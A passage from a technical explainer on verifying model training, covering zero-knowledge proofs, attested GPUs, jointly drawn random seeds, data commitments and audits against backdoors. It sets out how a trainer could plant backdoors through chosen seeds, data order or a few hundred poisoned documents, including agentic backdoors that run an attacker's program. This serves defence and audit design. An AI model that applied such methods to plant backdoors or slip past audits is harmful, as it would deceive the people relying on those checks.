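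Liao and colleagues measured single steps, and their system outputs a separate set of proofs for each step without folding them together. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving each step in 17 to 31 seconds and folding the proofs into one that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. There is good reason to doubt these figures, because Xia and colleagues could find no model size to go with them, and the 2025 paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects, such as monitoring people's breathing with Wi-Fi signals. Until someone reproduces the results, the slower figures from Liao and colleagues are a safer guide.

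A proof of fine-tuning also takes the original model as given, along with any backdoor it contains.

#### Large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that existing methods would make training a leading model about 500,000 times as expensive. They also point out that these methods prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the trainer must round the model's numbers to a fixed number of digits, while graphics processors use floating-point numbers and round differently. A recipient could agree to accept the fixed-point weights as its model, but a company that has already trained a model in the usual way cannot prove that run.

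Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of steps, using the processors' own number format. The trainer would hash intermediate results during training, and the auditor would later choose which steps to prove. The auditor would also install a device on the network cables to record hashes of the traffic between machines, so the trainer could not invent a run. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. They have not built the system, and they list thirteen open problems. As with replay, sampling will probably miss tampering that fits into one step.

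### Proving the result instead of the process

Liang and colleagues leave the training process out of the proof. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights, and only after that does the auditor reveal the test texts. The trainer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts. This order prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test texts or swapping in a better model for the test.

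The time a proof takes does not depend on how long training took. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations of the network. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

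A model with a backdoor passes this test. The signature backdoor, for instance, does not change the answer to any text the auditor can feasibly choose, so it does not change the score. The proof is a more trustworthy version of the bank's accuracy test and is useful when the trainer keeps the weights secret, but it misses the same backdoors. Liang and colleagues caution against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

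In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied how a recipient with little data could question an untrusted trainer to verify that a model's error rate is close to the lowest that any model of a given type can achieve. An undetectable backdoor changes the error rate by a negligible amount, so a backdoored model can also meet this standard.

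*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter alternative for simple models, in which the trainer proves that its weights are close to the mathematically best ones for the committed data. In a logistic regression, the score of an application x is ⟨w, x⟩, where w is the list of weights. If w is within a distance δ of the best weights, the score of any application, even one designed by a fraudster, differs from the best model's score by at most δ‖x‖. A small δ would leave Snoogle very little room for a backdoor, unless it had tampered with the data. The method requires a single best set of weights, and neural networks generally have many equally good ones.

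### Attested hardware

Many modern processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. It can also issue an attestation, a signed report identifying the program it loaded. A remote user can check the signature using the chip maker's certificates.

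An ordinary attestation covers the software but not the data it processed or the model it produced. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend it to both. Their system runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) and works as follows:

1. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and sends a random number along with the request.
2. A protected virtual machine loads the model and data and hashes them.
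3. It runs the operation, hashes the resulting model, and obtains a signed token from the GPU describing the GPU's own configuration.
4. It puts these measurements into a report. The Intel processor adds a measurement of the virtual machine's software, and a separate protected program signs the whole report.

The random number shows that the report is recent. The bank would learn from the report that a program with a certain hash ran on genuine chips, read data with a certain hash, and produced weights with a certain hash, but the bank would not see the data.

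Large datasets do not fit into protected memory, so they have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap a record after the system hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Training reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*. In a simple version, the system turns each record into a large number and adds the numbers. The total depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order.

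#### Extending protection to GPUs

Processors with this feature have been common for years, but training needs GPUs, which gained protection only recently. NVIDIA's protected GPUs start in a protected mode and encrypt their traffic with the main processor. The newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the effect on performance by running the same work with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures two alternatives for older GPUs that have no protection.

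| Setup | Extra time or lost speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on protected B200s, well configured | 1–3% |
| Running a model on protected B200s, badly configured | 30–40% |
| Training on eight protected B200s | 10–13% |
| Training on ordinary GPUs, with spot checks by a protected processor | 4.4–14.9% |
| Training entirely inside a protected processor, without GPUs | 8.0–9.2 times as long |

Nearly all of the training overhead on the B200s comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. They also used a single machine, whereas the largest models train on thousands. PAL\*M added less than 11 percent overhead to common operations. Overhead of this size is still far smaller than the thousandfold increase from a proof. Attestation is also the only method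 in this section that a company could use today for a full training run of a large model.

Ge and colleagues designed a spot-checking system for training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual records. A protected processor keeps the weights, generates the noise and repeats a random sample of the GPU's work. The system reliably catches a trainer that cheats often. In their tests, a trainer that tampered with fewer than 50 steps gained little accuracy, so they accept that such a trainer may go undetected. This is reasonable when a company wants to skip the noise to gain accuracy, but a trainer planting a backdoor may need to tamper with only a few steps.

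#### Letting the enclave do the audit

Some trainers will not show their weights to an outside auditor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which a protected processor on the provider's premises audits the training instead. The client supplies the data and settings, and the provider fine-tunes its secret model on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps, and sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of every block. The client later picks blocks at random, and the protected processor recalculates them and reports whether the results match the hashes, without releasing the weights.

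This solves the problem of access but keeps two weaknesses of replay. The client would probably miss a single tampered block, and the comparison has to allow for rounding differences. The client also has to trust the provider's base model.

#### Trusting the chip maker

A cryptographic proof depends on mathematical assumptions, but trusting an attestation requires trusting the chip and the key that signs it. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel and NVIDIA built their hardware correctly. They leave out physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through things like timing. Researchers have published attacks of both kinds, including some that extract keys and some that place a device on the wires between a processor and its memory.

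Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of this technology. A bank that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company mainly worries about other customers and dishonest employees. But if Snoogle trains the classifier in its own building, the company that the attestation is meant to restrain has unlimited opportunity to open the machine. Someone who extracted a signing key could sign a report for a training run that never happened. The bank could reduce this risk by requiring Snoogle to train on machines that a third company owns and guards.

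Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object on political grounds that a handful of companies design all of this hardware, and governments that distrust those companies or their home countries are unlikely to accept the companies' signatures as evidence in an international agreement. They estimate that designing and deploying purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

### A faithful run of the wrong program

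If cryptographic proofs were free and attested hardware were perfect, the bank would know that Snoogle had followed the specification exactly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) says the guarantee applies to a "correctly constructed" program, which follows its instructions.

This guarantee is very useful to a bank that wrote the program itself. If Snoogle wrote the program, it could include a signature check in the network's design and then truthfully prove that it had trained that network as specified. A proof is therefore most useful when outsiders can read the specification.

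Some systems keep the specification secret. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hides the model's architecture from the auditor because companies regard it as a trade secret. The auditor can require proofs of particular claims, such as how much computing power the run used, but cannot inspect the design for anything suspicious. Attestation raises a similar difficulty, since the report identifies the program only by its hash. To connect that hash to source code that people have read, someone has to build the program from that code and get an identical file, which reproducible builds make possible.

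The same limit applies to the data. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can confirm that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

Even a bank that wrote the program and supplied all the data has to specify where the random numbers come from. Otherwise, neither a proof nor an attestation would rule out the cosine-network backdoor.

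## Who chooses the random numbers

Replays, cryptographic proofs and attestations can all confirm that Snoogle trained the classifier as specified from its starting weights, but they don't show how Snoogle drew those weights. Tampering with that draw is enough to plant the white-box backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues.

Examining the numbers afterward doesn't help much. Some replay methods test whether the starting weights look random, but Choi and colleagues warn that these tests are loose enough for a trainer to choose starting weights to its advantage. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can detect the tampered numbers in the cosine network. A fair coin is as likely to give ten heads in a row as any other particular sequence of ten tosses, so the bank needs evidence about how the numbers were produced.

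### One seed instead of millions of numbers

The bank can start by requiring the training program to derive all its random numbers from one short seed, using a public generator. A trainer who directly writes a network's million starting weights, each 32 bits long, can choose among 2 to the power of 32 million lists of weights. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2²⁵⁶ lists, and the planted weights of the cosine network are almost certainly not among them.

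Snoogle would instead have to find a seed that produces a backdoor. Suppose each hidden unit's weights, combined with the secret key, must give a value within 0.01 of a whole number plus one half. Ordinary random weights meet this condition about 2 percent of the time, so in a small network with 100 hidden units, all of them would meet it for about one seed in 10¹⁷⁰. Finding a key that fits weights already drawn is no easier, because it requires solving the same hard lattice problem.

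Publishing a seed is therefore much stronger evidence of honest sampling than publishing the random numbers themselves. Snoogle must not have designed the generator, since it could write one that turns a harmless-looking seed into planted weights. Someone also has to choose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies: the recipient supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it sampled the randomness correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together.

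### The bank supplies the seed

The bank can toss a coin 256 times and send Snoogle the results. The bank can then generate the starting weights itself, which takes very little computing, and check them against Snoogle's commitment.

The bank should send the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the data and the program. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which a trainer who knows the current weights makes up examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. No known method lets a trainer do this before it knows the weights.

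This arrangement reassures the bank, but a regulator or a customer would have to trust that the bank chose the seed at random. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take a seed from each future user.

### Tossing a coin together

Manuel Blum described a way around this in 1981, for two people who distrust each other and want to toss a coin over the telephone. A version that uses hashes works like this:

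1. **Commit:** Snoogle picks 256 random bits, a, and sends the bank their hash.
2. **Reply:** The bank picks 256 random bits, b, and sends them openly.
3. **Reveal:** Snoogle sends a, and the bank checks it against the hash.
4. **Combine:** Both compute the seed s = a ⊕ b, which has a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

If a begins 1011 and b begins 0110, the seed begins 1101. Snoogle fixed a before it saw b, so if the bank tossed fairly, every bit of the seed is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bank can't steer the seed either, because it knows only the hash of a when it picks b. Without the commitment, whoever went second could produce any seed it liked.

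The protocol works with any number of parties. Each party commits to a contribution, and once all have committed, they reveal their contributions, which are combined into the seed. One honest party is enough to make the seed random, so a regulator, a consumer group, the bank and Snoogle could each contribute, and anyone who trusts one of them can trust the seed.

#### When one party walks away

Snoogle can work out the seed as soon as it receives b in step 2, but the bank has to wait until Snoogle reveals a. If Snoogle dislikes the result, it can say that its computer crashed and ask to start again. Suppose Snoogle wants the first bit to be 1. Its chance of getting a 1 is 50 percent if the bank allows no restarts, 75 percent with one, and over 99.9 percent with ten. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can remove this kind of advantage completely, though more elaborate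 ones can make it small.

For a whole seed, each restart gives Snoogle one more try. Snoogle would need about a billion crashes to get a seed with a one-in-a-billion property, and the bank would presumably object long before that. Between two companies, a contract under which a party that fails to reveal loses the job is probably enough protection.

Larger groups need a rule for members that drop out. If the others continue without the missing bits, a member that reveals last can choose between two seeds, one with its bits and one without. Ten members that collude and reveal last can choose among 1,024 seeds. To prevent this, each member can split its bits into pieces beforehand and give them to the others, so that any majority can reconstruct the bits. This works as long as most members are honest.

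### Deriving the seed from the data

Coin flipping requires somebody other than the trainer to take part before training starts. Choi and colleagues avoid this by computing the seed from the training data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training records, H is a public hash function, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns s into the order in which the model processes the records. The last records in that order can serve as the held-out set, so the trainer can't choose the test records. An auditor needs only the hashes of the records to recompute s.

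Changing a single character in one record gives an unrelated seed, and so different starting weights and a different training order. Choi and colleagues designed the scheme so that a trainer could not find a second, innocent-looking dataset that would produce the same model through honest training. Their argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which they acknowledge no real function is.

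#### Four billion tries

The scheme is weaker against a trainer that tries different seeds and keeps a favorable one. The number r lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data, but it can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, which gives a dishonest trainer many possible seeds to choose from.

Suppose Snoogle has taken money from 30 borderline applicants, each of whom would be approved in half of all honest training runs, independently of the others. The chance that a given seed leads to approval for all 30 is about one in a billion. Among 4.3 billion seeds, about four should work, and there is a 98 percent chance that at least one does. If the loan classifier takes one second to train, 1,000 processors would find such a seed in about 12 days on average. Snoogle could then deliver the model with an accurate transcript, and every replayed step would match. The model would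 have no trigger or backdoor key, and the only suspicious thing about it would be that all 30 applicants were approved.

With a large language model, each try would require a full training run, so a trainer could search only for properties visible in the starting weights or the data order. There are far fewer of these, and the cosine-network backdoor isn't one of them, for the reason given above.

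Restricting r to a few values would help less than it seems, because the seed also depends on the dataset's initial order, which the trainer chooses. Dropping a record or adding a space to one also changes the seed. Unless someone else has fixed the data, the trainer can try as many seeds as their computing budget allows.

The scheme also needs the data in advance. If data arrive in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch. But Choi and colleagues say the scheme doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

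### Public beacons

A public randomness beacon gives the trainer far fewer tries. Snoogle publishes a hash of its data, program and settings, then hashes that commitment together with the beacon's next value to get the seed. Snoogle can't know the seed while it is still choosing the data. The bank doesn't have to take part, and anyone can check the seed years later if a reliable record shows the commitment came before the beacon value.

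Snoogle could still publish a thousand slightly different commitments, train a model from each and deliver the one it prefers. The bank can prevent this by accepting only one commitment per contract. A person who downloads a model has no contract and would need some public register of how many commitments the publisher made.

The bank also has to trust the beacon, because anyone who learned its values early could again try many seeds and pick one that suited them. Some beacons divide this trust among several organizations, which jointly sign each value using pairing-based cryptography, a technique built on elliptic curves. Someone who recovered the group's signing key could compute every future value.

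That possibility became less remote in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to replace older cryptography immediately. Its advisory lists pairing-based cryptography among the algorithms operators should look for. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the alternatives that Valsorda takes as a hint. Coin flipping with hashes doesn't depend on elliptic curves, so a cautious bank could combine the beacon's value with random bits of its own.

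### Fixing the order of the data

If the seed sets only the starting weights, the trainer can still choose the order of the data. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a trainer can teach a model a chosen behavior just by reordering ordinary training examples. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on the current batch, so a trainer who knows the weights can pick the batch that moves them in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the order from the seed as well.

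The memorization test takes little compute, but it can confirm only that the trainer used each record in the right segment of the run. A trainer could rearrange records within a segment, and the auditor would notice only by replaying that segment. Many training programs also switch off random units or crop images at random, and the seed has to control those choices too.

### Two precedents from cryptography

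#### A generator with a backdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. The NSA supplied its constants, and whoever chose them could have done so in a way that let them predict all later output from a short stretch of it. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts news reports from September 2013 indicating that the NSA had put a backdoor in the generator, as part of a program with a budget of $250 million a year.

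A generator like this could defeat an audit, though it would not let Snoogle choose a model's starting weights. If the auditor used the generator to pick which segments of a training run to replay, a trainer who knew the secret could predict the choice and tamper with the other segments. So the bank should ask where the generator's constants came from, even when it tosses its own coins to produce the seed.

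#### Seeds that nobody could explain

NIST's standard elliptic curves, published in 2000, now protect much of the web. The designers made each curve by hashing a seed, so anyone could confirm that the curve came from its seed. But according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a secret weakness in some curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, just as Snoogle could try values of r.

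Cryptographers told a story that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and had later forgotten the wording. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that suspicion of the curves was reasonable given what the agency had done with Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves by exploiting 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed, or about 10²¹ possible seeds.

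In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program, which starts from a time in seconds, generates candidate seeds in sequence, and rejects those that give invalid curves. The seed for P-256, the best-known of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate generated from a time in the early hours of August 16, 1997.

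Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates, it would have had only about a billion seeds to choose from. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, r alone gives a trainer four times as many choices. The technique of Bernstein and Lange needs a trillion times as many seeds as the NSA would have had.

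A billion tries were harmless here because nobody knows of a weakness that affects one curve in a billion. In a trained model, it is easy to name properties with those odds, as with the 30 applicants. Choosing a seed honestly doesn't guarantee a strong curve, either. P-256 is among the curves that Valsorda now suspects are weak, based on his reading of the NSA's advisory. Similarly, drawing the starting weights honestly rules out a key planted in them, but the model can still have natural adversarial examples.

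### Publishing the method

Doubts about the curves lasted so long because the people involved could not remember how they had made the seeds. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes how this gradually weakened trust in widely used encryption. A few lines of documentation in 1997 would have answered most of the questions.

Some designers tried to avoid suspicion by using famous numbers. In 2005, the Brainpool group derived its curves from the digits of π and e, which nobody could have rigged. But designers still choose which number to use and how to turn its digits into a curve, so they have to publish the method before anyone sees the results.

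Valsorda found about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the agency skipped the rest. A similar problem arises in machine learning, because honest trainers often run the same program with several seeds and keep the best model. If Snoogle publishes only the seed it kept, the bank can't tell whether Snoogle tried three seeds or three billion. Snoogle could settle this by committing to a list of, say, 20 seeds before training and then accounting for all 20 runs.

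## Committing to the training data

Suppose the bank has read Snoogle's training program, the two chose the seed together by tossing coins, and an auditor has replayed every step and got exactly the same results. The classifier can still have a backdoor that it learned from the data. If the training records include applications with some odd feature, all labeled "repaid", the classifier will learn to approve applications with that feature.

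Poisoned data can install only backdoors that are easier to learn than the signature backdoor, but a tester still has to guess the trigger. Planting such a backdoor can take surprisingly little data.

### How few documents it takes

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, large language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the public web. Developers then use smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant, which is called post-training. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the pretraining data.

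Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science.

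They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of clean data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. The backdoor didn't take hold in any model with 100 documents, but it did at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

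The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase. Anthropic describes such behaviors as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training.

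They did find the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the training data, though no backdoor took hold in their 161 fine-tuning runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

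#### More harmful behavior

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a much more dangerous behavior and included post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data to be agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. The researchers ran each agent 32 times on every prompt that contained the trigger and counted the prompts on which it tried to run the program at least once.

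| Poisoned documents | Runs | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0–1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6–20.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | 18 | 2.1–92.7% (averages of three runs) |

Even 2,500 documents had almost no effect on this behavior. They were shorter than those in the 2025 study, about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, but together they contained slightly more text than the 250 documents that had worked before. An attacker who wants a harmful agent probably needs far more than 250 documents, at least at these model sizes.

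Even with 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the more effective of two triggers activated the backdoor on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Clean post-training did not remove it. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent, so an accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

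Larger models are not always more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favor one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the planted preference, but models with 709 million or more kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues planted a different behavior and used different model sizes, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

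Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text that an outsider adds to a web page would end up in a training set. Outsiders can comment on about 3.4 percent of pages, text extraction keeps about 72 percent of those comments, and about 5.5 percent of the resulting documents pass the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13 percent of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open dataset.

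An honest trainer can therefore deliver a backdoored model without knowing it. A dishonest trainer doesn't have to get poisoned data past a filter. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison a large part of the training data, or all of it.

### Fixing the data before training

The bank can at least make Snoogle settle on its data before training starts. Snoogle hashes each record together with its own random string, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes, and sends the bank the root and the number of records. With four records, d₁ to d₄, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

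root = H( H(h₁ ∘ h₂) ∘ H(h₃ ∘ h₄) )

where H is the hash function and ∘ joins two strings.

To prove that d₃ is in the dataset, Snoogle reveals d₃ and its random string, the neighboring hash h₄, and the combined hash H(h₁ ∘ h₂). The bank hashes d₃ with its random string to get h₃, hashes h₃ together with h₄, hashes the result together with H(h₁ ∘ h₂), and checks that it gets the root. Snoogle can't pass off a different record as the third one without finding two inputs with the same hash. The bank learns nothing useful about the other three records.

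For a billion records, the proof takes 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. The path through the tree also shows the record's position, so the commitment fixes the records' order as well as their content.

The root should go somewhere that records the date, such as a public log. Otherwise Snoogle could build the tree after training and claim it had done so earlier.

#### Proving that a record is absent

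Showing that a record is in the tree takes one path. The usual way to show that a record is absent without opening every leaf is to sort the leaves by hash. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 41, 63 and 88, and the bank wants to know whether the dataset contains a document whose hash is 57. Snoogle proves that 41 is in position 2 and 63 is in position 3. No leaf can lie between those positions, so 57 isn't in the tree.

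This proof works only if the leaves are in order. If Snoogle had put 57 after 88, the same two paths would still seem to show that 57 was absent. Either an auditor who sees every hash must check the order of all the leaves, or Snoogle must prove it in zero knowledge. The random strings that protect records from guessing also make it harder for the bank to check for its own document, because it can't compute the document's hash without them.

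The larger problem is that a hash identifies only an exact copy. If Snoogle adds a space to the document, it can truthfully prove that the original isn't in the training data. Liu and Sharma partly address this by also recording a *rolling hash* of each training batch, a kind of hash that is quick to update as a window slides along a text. A checker can then find copied passages inside longer records, but not paraphrases.

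Exclusion proofs are therefore useful for checking whether a company trained on specific data, such as a test set or a novel. They are much less useful against a backdoor, because the bank would already need to have the poisoned record to ask about it.

### Connecting the data to the weights

A root alone is evidence only that a dataset existed. Snoogle could commit to 100,000 clean records and train on those plus 250 others. To rule this out, the bank needs evidence that every batch came from the committed records and that nothing else affected the weights.

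In a full replay, the auditor checks at each step that every record in the batch has a valid path to the root and is in the position the seed prescribes. A zero-knowledge proof can include the same check. Attested hardware can hash the records as the training program reads them, as in the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues. Choi and colleagues strengthen the connection by hashing the data into the seed.

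The records in the tree also have to be the text the model is trained on. Developers filter web text, remove duplicates and increasingly have a language model rewrite it. If Snoogle commits only to the raw text, it could introduce the poison in one of these steps. It should either commit to the processed text as well or let the auditor repeat the processing. Processing can also remove poison from the raw text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

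### Whether the data are clean

If all of this works, the bank knows which data produced the classifier and that Snoogle committed to them before training, but not whether the data are clean.

The obvious next step is to read some of the records. Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and an auditor reads a random sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains even one poisoned document is

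1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 percent. For an even chance of seeing one, the auditor would have to read about 2.8 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about 23 years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to recognize the poisoned document.

A program can scan all the documents, but a filter that wrongly flags 1 clean document in 1,000 would flag a million of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A developer can spare a million documents, so filtering is still a sensible precaution, but it can't prove that the remaining data is clean. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, suppressed a variety of attacks in tests with 19 attack configurations. However, it also removes examples from collections that contain no poison, and attackers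 who adapt to it remain a problem.

The bank's position is better because its dataset is small. If 250 of 100,000 loan records are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. The bank could also supply all the records, compute the root itself, and check every label against its own books. Snoogle could not then add any records. But applicants wrote much of their content, so an outsider could still have influenced them.

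Committing also helps after training. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. A commitment preserves this advantage by keeping a dishonest trainer from replacing the data later. If someone invents a better filter in two years, the bank can have it run on exactly the records that trained its classifier. The records must still exist by then, so the contract should require Snoogle to keep them or deposit a copy with a third party.

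### Forged datasets

Without a commitment, a trainer can sometimes make up a different dataset that seems to explain the same weights. Thudi and colleagues showed this in 2022 while studying *unlearning*, in which a company removes the influence of one person's data from a model. They wanted to know whether anyone could verify the removal by examining the model.

A training step uses only the average of the changes computed from the examples in a batch, so different batches can produce the same update. In a model with one weight, two examples that produce changes of 2 and 4 have an average of 3, as do two that produce changes of 1 and 5. A trainer that used the first pair could claim to have used the second. For small image classifiers, Thudi and colleagues found replacement batches that produced updates close to the originals. They concluded that neither the finished weights nor a log of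 the training run can prove that a company left a particular example out.

Other researchers have disputed how practical forging is. A real model has at least thousands of weights, and the averages would have to agree for all of them. In 2023, Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same update. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including some that the earlier method counted as forgeable. Thudi and colleagues had accepted updates that nearly matched, while Baluta and colleagues required exact matches and showed that small errors grow into visible differences as training continues. Forging is therefore mainly a danger when the auditor allows a tolerance, as in the early replay methods.

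Committing first removes most of the remaining danger. A forger works backward from a finished run, looking for innocent records that fit its weights. If Snoogle has to publish the root before anyone draws the seed, it doesn't yet know any of the weights. Training a model in secret beforehand doesn't help, because the new seed gives different starting weights. Choi and colleagues say that fixing the order in advance also rules out the forged transcripts that another group produced for small networks in 2022.

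As with seeds, the bank should accept only one commitment per contract. If a person wants proof that a company never used their data, the company must have committed to its training data before the training run, because a commitment made after the complaint proves very little.

### Data that appear during training

Some data don't exist when training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the scores determine the next update. The attempts depend on the model's weights at that point in training, so nobody can hash the attempts in advance.

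The trainer can commit beforehand to everything that produces the model's attempts, including the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds. It can then hash each batch of attempts and add the hash to a dated log before using the batch. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, an auditor can start from a checkpoint, regenerate the attempts and compare the hashes. This check fails when the attempts involve the outside world, because an auditor can't reload a web page as it was during training or ask a human rater to give the same score again. In those cases, the auditor can use the log to confirm what data the trainer used, but not that the data came from where the trainer says it did.

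Choi and colleagues' method for data that arrive in batches uses a new seed for each batch. It works only if a batch has too many possible orders for the trainer to try them all. Ten records have about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can go through quickly, while 35 records have about 10⁴⁰.

Text that another model wrote before training began is easier to handle, since the trainer can commit to it like any other dataset. The trainer should also commit to the model that wrote the text and the prompts used, because a reader may not see anything wrong with the text itself. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned fine-tuning sets of this kind, and none of 11 data-cleaning methods reliably fixed them. In this case, the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number.

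### What the law requires publishers to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The rule also covers free and open models, so people who download models should benefit. Companies that released a model before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

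The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Companies have to name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and say whether they used synthetic data. For text they collected from the web, they must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. They give the total size of the data only in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

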